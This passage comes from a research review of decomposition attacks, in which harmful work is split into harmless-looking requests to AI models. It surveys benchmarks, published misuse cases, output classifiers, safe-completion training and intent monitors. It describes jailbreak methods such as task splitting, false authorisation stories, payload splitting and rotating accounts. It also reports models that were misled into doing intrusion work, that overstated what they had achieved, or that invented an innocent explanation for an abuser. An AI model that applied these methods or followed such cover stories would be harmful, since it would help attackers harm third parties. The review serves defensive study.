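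Li and colleagues also tested human attackers, which the text experiments had not. Four security experts who did not know the paper's methods each divided 25 tasks by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39% of these tasks when given them whole and 93% when they were divided. The automated sequences had reached 88% on a different sample of 100 tasks, so people were at least roughly as good as a model at dividing tasks.

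Both benchmarks use requests fixed in advance, a limitation that *TACT-Bench* (2026) points out in Li and colleagues' test. A real attacker can adapt to each reply, which worked much better than a fixed plan in the text experiments. *Helpful to a Fault* tests agents with follow-up requests adapted to their replies, and it also reports that agents completed substantially more illicit tasks than with single prompts. Success rates from fixed sequences therefore probably underestimate what a persistent attacker could do.

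### ToolShield and what it costs

ToolShield prepares an agent before anyone uses it. The agent reads the documentation for a new tool, works out how someone could misuse the tool by itself or in combination with others, and writes test cases. It runs the tests in an isolated environment, reviews what happened, and turns the results into short safety lessons. These lessons go into the agent's context window in every later session, with no retraining.

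The lessons reduced completion of the multi-request tasks by 30 points on average, and by 50 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest drop. They also reduced that model's completion of whole harmful tasks from 44.7% to 9.6%, so they seem to make an agent less likely to use tools dangerously in general. On the experts' sequences, completion fell from 93% to 18%.

In a comparison of defences on 100 tasks, LlamaFirewall, which screens prompts and also checks the agent's execution, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate only from 88% to 85%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 81% to 79%. ToolShield lowered the rates to 15% for Claude and 57% for Gemini. A monitor that read Claude's whole run lowered Claude's rate to 16%, and the monitor and ToolShield together lowered it to 7%. On these tasks, defences that could take the earlier requests into account did far better than LlamaFirewall, at least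 with Claude.

The running cost is modest. Generating the lessons cost between $0.16 and $1.06 each, depending on the model. The full set for five tools takes up roughly 2,500 to 6,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of context. In the 100-task comparison, ToolShield added $0.66 in computing charges and the monitor added $1.22.

ToolShield's effect on honest users is less certain. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it caused no refusals in 170 benign tasks, and the completion rate fell from 95.3% to 94.1%, which could be due to chance. However, even a true refusal rate of nearly 2% could produce no refusals in 170 tries, and these general tasks did not resemble attacks. The researchers also tried ten borderline tasks to test whether the lessons were too broad, and the agent completed all ten.

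Wang and colleagues reran ToolShield on six open models, using its published lessons. They measured how often the agent's final response was not a refusal, which is a looser standard than completing the task. This rate fell from 84% to 55% for attacks, close to the original 30-point effect, and from 93% to 91% for benign conversations that used the same tools. Their agreement on the size of the effect is reassuring because they were promoting a rival defence.

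All of these tests of ToolShield let the agent read the earlier requests, whereas DecompBench clears the history between parts. If the history were cleared, the lessons would still be in the context window of each new session, but the agent could apply them only to the current part and to whatever it found in the files.

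## Reported misuse of deployed systems

AI companies and security firms have published several cases of people dividing harmful work among many requests. In most of the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and a model divided them, whereas real attackers set their own goals and can also lie to the model, open new accounts or move to another company's product. In the published cases, the attackers usually misled the model about their purpose as well as splitting their requests, which makes it hard to tell how much the splitting helped them.

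### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case is an espionage campaign cited in the DecompBench paper. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group's software divided each intrusion into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing login details and extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

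The operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, but it also says that dividing up the tasks hid the wider purpose from the instances doing the work. The effects of the lie and the division are hard to separate here. Testing a password on a company's network is routine when the company has agreed to it but otherwise a crime, so the individual tasks looked harmless partly because of the lie.

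Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the campaign. Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks afterwards, which suggests that the earlier versions had missed it too. Anthropic eventually detected the attack in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained, and spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, including one in which Claude had searched a technology company's databases for proprietary information. Claude also claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

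### Malware built in pieces

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking developer who asked ChatGPT for malicious code and was refused. The developer then asked for building blocks, such as code that handles data stored by a browser, and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. OpenAI considers these pieces harmless unless someone puts them to malicious use. It doesn't mention the developer giving a false reason for wanting them, so the splitting itself seems to have got the developer past the refusals.

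OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed the developer, who kept returning to the same code from a small number of accounts. It says its investigators generally look for patterns of behaviour because single requests of this kind are ambiguous. It could not verify what the developer did with the code, but found no evidence that ChatGPT had provided capabilities unavailable from public sources. That finding doesn't address how much time the developer saved, which can matter a lot to someone writing malware.

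Another Russian-speaking developer went much further to keep requests apart. OpenAI calls this operation ScopeCreep in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The developer registered each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, used the account for one conversation about one small improvement to a piece of Windows malware, and then abandoned it. OpenAI still found the accounts, though it says only that it did so through its large-scale process for detecting cyber abuse.

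Some of the requests may have revealed the developer's intent on their own, since one was for code to exempt files from antivirus scans. The developer had hidden the malware in a fake copy of a video game tool. The hosting site removed it, and OpenAI saw no evidence that it had spread widely.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, comes closest to comparing whole requests with divided ones. An Iranian user with free accounts under 16 one-person organisations built fake login pages, surveillance software and web pages for delivering malware to people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over smaller, later sessions.

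Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the divided requests, which would make the comparison much more useful. It also doesn't say how it found the accounts or whether the tools reached any victims. The user built and tested the tools with Claude but didn't use it to run attacks with them.

### Rockets, purchasing and biology

The same Anthropic report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The company found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons development and banned the accounts.

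By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but the group had already built a set of simulation tools that runs without Claude, so it could keep using them after the ban.

In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says such activity is especially hard to prevent because requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists all seem mundane. But real attackers don't always divide their work as carefully as benchmark designers do. This user also had Claude write briefings that explicitly described the plan as a way around European trade controls, and a filter could have caught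 those briefings without any knowledge of the other requests.

Filters that block most of a subject seem to have been more effective. One researcher planned experiments on bird flu that could have made the virus more dangerous, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's biology classifiers confined this work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. The company judges that the models' help was mostly clerical. It does not claim that this researcher, or any other in its biology cases, intended harm.

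Another biology case shows how people can avoid such a filter without dividing a question. A platform that gave scientists in blocked countries access to American models sent Claude the requests Claude would answer and sent sensitive ones to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

### Divided work without a decomposition attack

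People also divide work for ordinary reasons. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's report describes groups that appeared to apply for remote technology jobs under false identities. Their behaviour resembled schemes investigators have linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine who or where they were. The core operators used ChatGPT to produce résumés in bulk, write advertisements for contractors and research ways to control company laptops from abroad. People who seemed to be contractors used it to complete applications and answer interview questions.

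The requests were separate because different people were doing different jobs, and OpenAI does not suggest that anyone split them up to get past a filter. Many would have looked normal, since honest applicants also ask for help with résumés. OpenAI banned the accounts but doesn't say how it found them, and it could not tell whether the applications succeeded. It says the use of ChatGPT at every stage exposed more of the scheme to its investigators. Dividing work can therefore also help a provider detect misuse, if all the parts go to that provider and someone connects them.

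The explosion in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 is even weaker evidence. A US Army soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel. He died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police later said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device.

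OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. If so, the answers were more convenient than a web search but added little else. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but the topics the police listed are easy to look up. Neither the police nor OpenAI said that he had divided a larger request to avoid a refusal. He may have just asked questions one at a time, as most people do.

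### What attackers' own logs contain

The company reports all begin with misuse that a company noticed, whereas *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, begins with records of prompts from attackers' computers. These computers ran coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the records online.

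*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) makes splitting its headline finding, but Talos itself gives at least as much weight to simple lies. Talos lists splitting work across sessions and files as an effective method, but says one of the most common methods was claiming to own the equipment under attack. Other attackers said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Some wrote a general claim of permission into the assistant's saved memory, so it applied to every later session. Talos doesn't count how often attackers used each method or how often each worked.

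Talos's clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a set of tools that ran break-ins from start to finish without human help. Its operators created more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 numbered procedures, and no agent had the whole objective. They also disguised the work by giving the agents instructions in neutral language. Talos found evidence of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that any safeguard had reacted. Talos mentions that software of this kind may run partly on local models with no safeguards. If Hephaestus did, the lack of reaction would be less surprising.

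Talos attributes the success of Hephaestus to safeguards judging each request on its own. This is not true of all current products, since OpenAI, for example, combines safety signals from different conversations. Legitimate software also commonly uses specialised agents, so their presence in an attacker's toolkit doesn't show that the attacker chose them to avoid detection, even if they had that effect.

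In another of the logs, a model recognised the misuse too late. The user said he was testing his home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline by flooding it with traffic. After some questions, the model built the tools. It began to object as the conversation revealed more about the real targets and large numbers of hijacked devices connected to the system. By then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and he already had a basic version of what he wanted. The earlier messages helped the model recognise his purpose, but only after it had given him the code.

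### Separating the split from the lie

A few cases give some idea of what lying can do by itself. In one of Talos's logs, a user was running a bulk email operation with tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of his own website. The model reversed its judgement and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. The user had not divided the request and had hardly changed it, so the false claim almost certainly caused the reversal.

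The case of the Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October report comes closest to a before-and-after comparison for splitting, because the developer made the smaller requests after being refused. Most other cases lack this sequence. To separate the effect of splitting from that of the false story, someone would have to send both the whole task and its parts, each with and without the story. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, but attackers have no reason to try every combination, and providers publish too little of the conversations for anyone to reconstruct the comparison.

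Attackers may give a false purpose or none at all. The espionage group gave a cover story, which Claude could in principle have questioned, for instance by asking for proof of authorisation. Models in some of Talos' logs did ask for proof. The malware developer who requested building blocks apparently gave no purpose, but most honest programmers don't give one either. Requiring an explanation for every ordinary piece of code would burden all of them, and an attacker could still lie.

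### The cases that never become public

A provider can report only the misuse it detects. This is an especially serious problem for judging decomposition attacks, because an attacker who divides a task well is less likely to be detected. ScopeCreep shows that a provider can catch someone who changes accounts after every conversation, but nobody knows how many others did the same and escaped detection.

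Providers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Readers can therefore learn from the report which methods exist, but can infer almost nothing about how common they are. Companies also have reasons to present themselves as vigilant and to play down how much their products helped, and outsiders can rarely check the underlying records.

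Very few reports give the number of similar-looking accounts that turned out to be harmless. In one partial exception, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In another Anthropic case, a Russian team was developing software for a drone swarm, but eight of the nine accounts linked to the team did only ordinary freelance work. Without such figures for the other cases, readers can't tell whether the pattern that exposed an attacker would also have flagged hundreds of innocent people.

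An absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the models in its reported cases. The safeguards may have driven attackers away. Employees of the Chinese company Zhipu, who were trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of American models, did abandon Fable for models whose safeguards they considered weaker. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had used Fable successfully without being noticed.

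Talos's sample avoids the bias of relying on providers' detection, but it consists of people who left their chat logs exposed. They are probably more careless than average and may also be less careful about dividing their requests. Talos also could not always tell criminals from security professionals. One user seemed to be a legitimate researcher, having written instructions that listed which systems were off limits and how much each type of flaw paid. Others used the same vocabulary but showed no sign of having permission.

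Providers may also come to see less of the misuse. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called providers' reports on misuse a "brief window" because he expected attackers to run models on their own machines within a year. By late 2026 this had only partly happened, and many attackers still used commercial services. But when a model refused to help one of Talos's subjects attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, he switched to an uncensored model that did the work. In at least one case, his agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

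## Tests of filters that read the model's output

Many of these attackers lied about their purpose, which should help them less against a filter that reads the answer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simple case, in which attackers tried to make a model reveal secret values. A filter that searched each answer for those values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed.

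That filter had a complete list of what to block. Nobody can write such a list for chemical weapons or malware, so developers train classifiers to recognise harmful answers, or train the model itself not to write them.

### Reading only the answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a filter that Anthropic built against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model with no training to refuse then wrote example requests and answers of each kind, and the researchers varied these by translating, rewording and disguising them. A language model trained on the examples became the filter. It works while the guarded model is still writing:

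1. The guarded model produces the next token.
2. The filter reads the answer so far, without the request, and estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful.
3. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the user receives the token and the process repeats.

The filter has to stop the answer before the dangerous part appears, because the user will already have read anything shown before the filter acts. In a simulation with about 10,000 attacks, the filter stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of them.

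A filter that reads only the model's answers has little text to process. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, the answers averaged about 600 tokens and the inputs about 19,300. But the filter can't interpret an answer written in a code that the user and the model agreed on earlier. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a prompt filter trained to block attempts to set up such codes. Nearly all their results are for the two filters combined.

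Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field, and could earn up to $15,000 for finding one. None of the techniques in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions, even when an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's. By that standard, the techniques in nine reports got answers to more than six questions. One apparent complete success came from a software fault that let text through after the filter had flagged it.

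The grading probably overstated how useful the attacks were. It checked answers for expected technical details, and some attackers raised their scores by getting the model to write very long answers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) later found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that grading of this kind detected only 10.5% of mistakes deliberately added to chemical procedures, so some of the answers counted as successes may not have worked.

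The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

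An average refusal rate over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite a refusal rate of 26% for the 2025 system on a set of difficult chemistry questions. When they sent their own questions about making harmless chemicals to a demonstration system guarded by a classifier, it refused 99.92% of them.

On a sample of prompts from the contest, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the prompt filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other two defenses. The researchers didn't report how well it worked by itself, so it's hard to say how much of the protection came from reading answers.

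### Reading the answer with the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around separate prompt and output filters. In one, a form of payload splitting, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless text, such as computer code, and had the model reassemble the request and answer it. The prompt filter could miss the scattered request, and the attacker could also have the model disguise its answer to get it past the output filter.

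Attackers also had the model replace sensitive names in its answer with innocent words, so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. The two filters together had enough information to detect the harm, but neither had both the request and the answer.

Anthropic's remedy was a single filter that first checks the request and then, as the model writes its answer, checks the answer in batches alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered requests often became detectable once the model started answering, because the reassembled text resembled the codes that the filter had learned to block. The filter can also use the request to interpret substituted words.

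Disguising a request or an answer also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. Guessing would get 25%, so one attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the other removed about half. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

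Running one large filter on every exchange took a lot of compute, so Anthropic added a first check that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger filter. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger filter, and the decision on that traffic depends on both the filter and the probe.

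The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk attack is one that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk attacks found | Queries by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
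| One filter for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a stronger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest result is the drop in extra computation. Anthropic puts the final system's figure at about 1%, which fits the table, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is 0.8%. Refusals fell less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. That comparison is between the new rate of 0.05% and the 0.38% reported in 2025, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

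The evidence that reading both sides of the conversation makes the filter stronger is reasonable but limited. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, a gap as large as 13 to 2 would occur by chance about one time in four, given their different numbers of queries. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. This difference is less likely to be due to chance, but the guarded models, rewards and some questions also changed between contests.

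Contestants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. The paper's footnotes give a reason for caution about this result. Contestants had also failed to find a jailbreak that got all eight answers in full detail from the two-filter cascade, but experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Training the model to leave things out

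OpenAI has tried to change the answers themselves. A model trained to refuse learns to decide whether a request is acceptable, and small changes in wording can reverse that decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked for the same details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 refused the prompt that sounded more suspicious and answered the other in full.

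Their alternative, safe completion, trains the model to be as helpful as it can without giving dangerous detail. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. It then practises on many prompts, and each answer earns a reward of

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, while a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it also earns little. The safety score depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. If the user openly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even general information.

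The researchers tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with another model judging the answers. GPT-5, which had this training, gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, and its safe answers were also more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, so a more informative comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training again made answers to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful.

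Safety did not improve in every test. On 620 biology prompts, the smaller model was no safer with safe-completion training than with refusal training, though its helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale. People who didn't know OpenAI's rules judged answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These results support safe completion more strongly as a way to avoid needless refusals than as a way to prevent harm.

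GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology tended to be less serious than o3's. The judge rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Leaving out details may not be enough to make an answer safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests safe completion on dual-use prompts, reports that general answers can still expose useful mechanisms, weak points and strategic information. An attacker could therefore learn the structure of a task from a general overview, then request each detail separately in a form that looks harmless.

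SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a newer OpenAI model on the *BioTIER* (2026) benchmark. With its safeguards in place, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of harmless biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. Because BioTIER measures refusals, it may not give credit for a cautious answer that leaves out the dangerous part. However, SecureBio found that the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information when it ran without the surrounding filters.

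*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to improve refusals rather than to catch more harmful requests. It adjusts a model's activations as the model answers, to try to add explanations and constructive alternatives, which may help honest users, without changing which requests the model refuses.

### When every answer is acceptable

An output filter can catch a forbidden answer if the model assembles it from the parts, but not if the user combines the model's answers elsewhere and each one is acceptable on its own. Checking the requests too doesn't help when they are also acceptable.

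Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured what a user could build by combining acceptable answers. Some of the people who attacked Anthropic's prototype divided harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how well this worked. They checked the model's answers for forbidden detail. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI likewise judged each answer separately.

In the closest direct test, a 2024 experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 checked answers as well as prompts. In the biology test with Mistral, it flagged at most about one answer in 18. Llama Guard is a much weaker filter than Anthropic's, so a modern system might do better.

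Brown and colleagues' later experiment gives some evidence about safe completion, which OpenAI used to train its GPT-5 models. The answers GPT-5 did give still helped the weak model, but the experiment can't show how GPT-5 would have done with ordinary refusal training. Similarly, Russinovich and colleagues' 2026 test of GPT-5.5 doesn't separate the effect of any check on answers from that of the other safeguards.

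Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a related danger with Anthropic's classifiers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on harmless answers from a Claude model guarded by the classifiers, then tested Llama on eight tasks about chemical weapons. The training closed 49.0% of the gap between Llama and a much more capable Claude model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. Training on harmless answers from a Claude model without the classifiers closed 47.2%, so the classifiers gave essentially no protection here, even though they had refused nearly all of the researchers' first set of questions. An AI judge scored the tasks and agreed with chemical weapons experts on 88% of the comparisons the experts made.

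This is strong evidence that acceptable answers can be useful for a forbidden purpose, but it isn't a test of a decomposition attack, in which each answer supplies part of a particular task. Here the answers improved the open model's general skill. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies answers that are combined where the provider can't see them, but its experiments concern defences that keep records of earlier requests.

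No published test appears to compare the same decomposition attack with and without a modern output filter, so the last column of the next table is mostly inferred from each filter's design.

| Design | Measured cost | Forbidden answer that the model reassembles | Acceptable answers that the user combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the answer | 23.7% more computation and 0.38 points more refusals, including a prompt filter | Can catch it if the answer is readable without the request | No forbidden answer to catch |
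| Reads the answer with the request | About 1% more computation, with 0.05% of real traffic refused | Can also catch many disguised answers | No forbidden answer to catch |
| Safe completion | Special training, and less detail for some honest users | Should withhold dangerous detail, but Yuan and colleagues report no separate test | May withhold detail from sensitive parts, but answers harmless ones in full |

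### Making each step harder

The best argument for output filters is that an attacker may need many good answers, and the filters can make each answer less reliable. An imperfect filter can therefore make a long project fail, even though Ball and colleagues' theorem rules out a perfect one under its assumptions.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project in which every step must succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their best attacker got full detail on six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker facing the filters gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

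0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The first two rows of the next table use these assumptions. The last two also allow a second attempt at each step, assuming that the attacker notices when the first attempt fails and that the two attempts are independent.

| Steps | Attempts at each step | Chance of success without filters | Chance of success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.7% | 0.0002% |
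| 10 | Up to 2 | 98% | 58% |
| 50 | Up to 2 | 88% | 7% |

With one attempt per step, the filters reduce the chance of finishing a 50-step project by a factor of more than 10,000. Allowing one retry per step lowers that factor to about 13. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could fix some errors by asking again, and they present the calculation only as an illustration. It still explains why a filter can matter more for a weapon, where a failed step may waste scarce materials or reveal the project, than for software, which an attacker can test again in seconds.

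These figures come from people asking for forbidden answers. If a task divides entirely into harmless parts, the filters withhold nothing and the chance per step stays at 95%. Many real tasks probably contain some parts that are hard to disguise as harmless, such as an exact quantity for a dangerous substance or a fix for a procedure that has gone wrong. An output filter can help by withholding those parts, even if it passes everything else.

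An output filter may not have to block the whole answer. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) includes a simple filter for biology assistants that scores answers for signs of practical detail, such as ordered steps and exact figures. Depending on the score, it passes the answer, adds a warning, removes some of the text or refuses. These signs are also common in ordinary laboratory instructions, so a filter that relied on them heavily would remove much of what honest scientists need.

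Kaunismaa and colleagues also measured how much less an attacker gains from harmless answers than from harmful ones. Training Llama on harmful answers about chemical weapons closed 50.9% of the gap, while training it on harmless chemistry answers closed 33.7%, about a third less. But harmless answers from a newer model, Claude Opus 4, closed 71.1%, more than the harmful answers from the older model. Withholding forbidden answers can therefore give less protection as models improve, even if the filter blocks every one.

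## Tests of monitors that infer intent within one conversation

An output filter has nothing to block when every answer is acceptable, but the whole conversation may still reveal the user's goal. For example, a user might ask three ordinary questions that together suggest a worrying purpose: where a named person works, when that office closes, and which streets lead from there to the person's home.

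Intent inference means estimating the purpose behind a user's requests. A developer can have the model state the likely intent before it answers, train a guard model on intent, or have a monitor rescore the whole conversation after each message. Most of the evidence on split requests concerns rescoring, because researchers have tested the other methods mainly on single disguised prompts.

### Asking for the intent before the answer

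Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, had a model write down the essential intention of a request, then answer the request in a second step under an instruction to follow safety policy. On models of that period, the method lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by 48 percentage points on average. It also slowed the models and made some less helpful. Llama 3 8B took 10.6 seconds per request instead of 7.4, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 78.8 to 69.6.

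An instruction alone was unreliable. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested it against PAIR, the automated jailbreak that keeps rewording a question. PAIR still succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and 60% of those to GPT-4.1 mini. The paper's method trains the model to state the intent. The training set had 100 disguised harmful requests, each with an explanation of what the user really wanted, and at least five harmless requests for every harmful one. After training, PAIR's success rate was 22% for Qwen and 40% for GPT-4.1 mini.

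Yeo and colleagues tested both methods on 250 harmless questions with alarming words in them, such as how to "smash" an exam. Prompting for intent led to more refusals of these questions, while training led to fewer for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The trained models learn to describe a purpose without labelling it safe or harmful, which may be why they refused fewer. Training lowered Llama's score on a science exam by 4.8 points but did not lower Qwen's.

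*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that infers intent by comparing the request with the answer while the model is still writing it. The defence finds passages that match in meaning, which should contain the real request without its disguise, and scores them for harm. On four older open models, it wrongly refused 1.6% to 3.1% of ordinary requests and 21% to 34% of harmless requests chosen to look harmful. Without it, the models refused 2% to 16% of those harmful-looking requests.

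The comparison also reduced the success rate of payload splitting, in which a harmful request arrives in fragments, from 12–17% to 2–5%, because the answer revealed what the fragments meant. But in a decomposition attack, each answer matches a harmless part, so the same comparison would point to a harmless intent.

### Training a guard on intent

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe the user's intent in 1,275 difficult prompts and to judge whether each prompt was harmful. The best guard trained on these descriptions averaged an F1 score of 0.836 on five public tests, compared with 0.809 for the best existing guard and 0.815 for GPT-5.4. A version rewarded only for correct verdicts reached 0.818, so rewarding accurate descriptions of intent helped. The guards take only 5 to 25 milliseconds per prompt. An F1 score doesn't measure how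 many harmless prompts a guard flags.

People often disagreed about the same prompts. Their verdicts had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that uncertainty carries over to a guard trained on such labels.

A basic version of the guard often missed harmful prompts because it treated the user's cover story as the real intent. It also flagged harmless prompts because they contained alarming words, sometimes even after describing the user's purpose correctly. The more elaborate training methods left about 30% of these errors uncorrected, and dual-use requests were prominent among them. This suggests the guard would struggle with split requests, since most of their parts are dual-use.

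*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower false-positive rates. Its guards refused between 0.0% and 1.8% of harmless prompts, while the other guards tested flagged between 2.5% and 20.8%. But its guards can rewrite a borderline request instead of refusing it, and the count ignores harmless requests that they rewrote. Rewriting also disadvantages honest users, who get answers to altered questions. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a small guard to identify intent, then risk type, then safety level, and reports an average F1 of 0.878 across prompts and responses.

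Ferrao and colleagues caution that their gains may not carry over to longer conversations, because they tested single prompts. A guard that receives only one part of a divided task also has little information for inferring the user's purpose.

### Rescoring the whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi of the University of Oxford, tests split requests directly. The benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic traces, which are transcripts of an agent using tools for a user. An earlier dataset supplied 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks divided in the same way. Google's open model Gemma 4 26B generated the agent's messages and the simulated results of its tool calls.

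Each harmful trace also has a second version with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. The other traces contain either refusals or prompt injections, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, which differ in their input and in what they evaluate. Each scores the conversation for suspicion as it unfolds, and a single score above the threshold flags the whole trace. The table compares four of them, all with Gemma as the monitor. It reports the highest recall each could reach while flagging at most 10% of the harmless traces.

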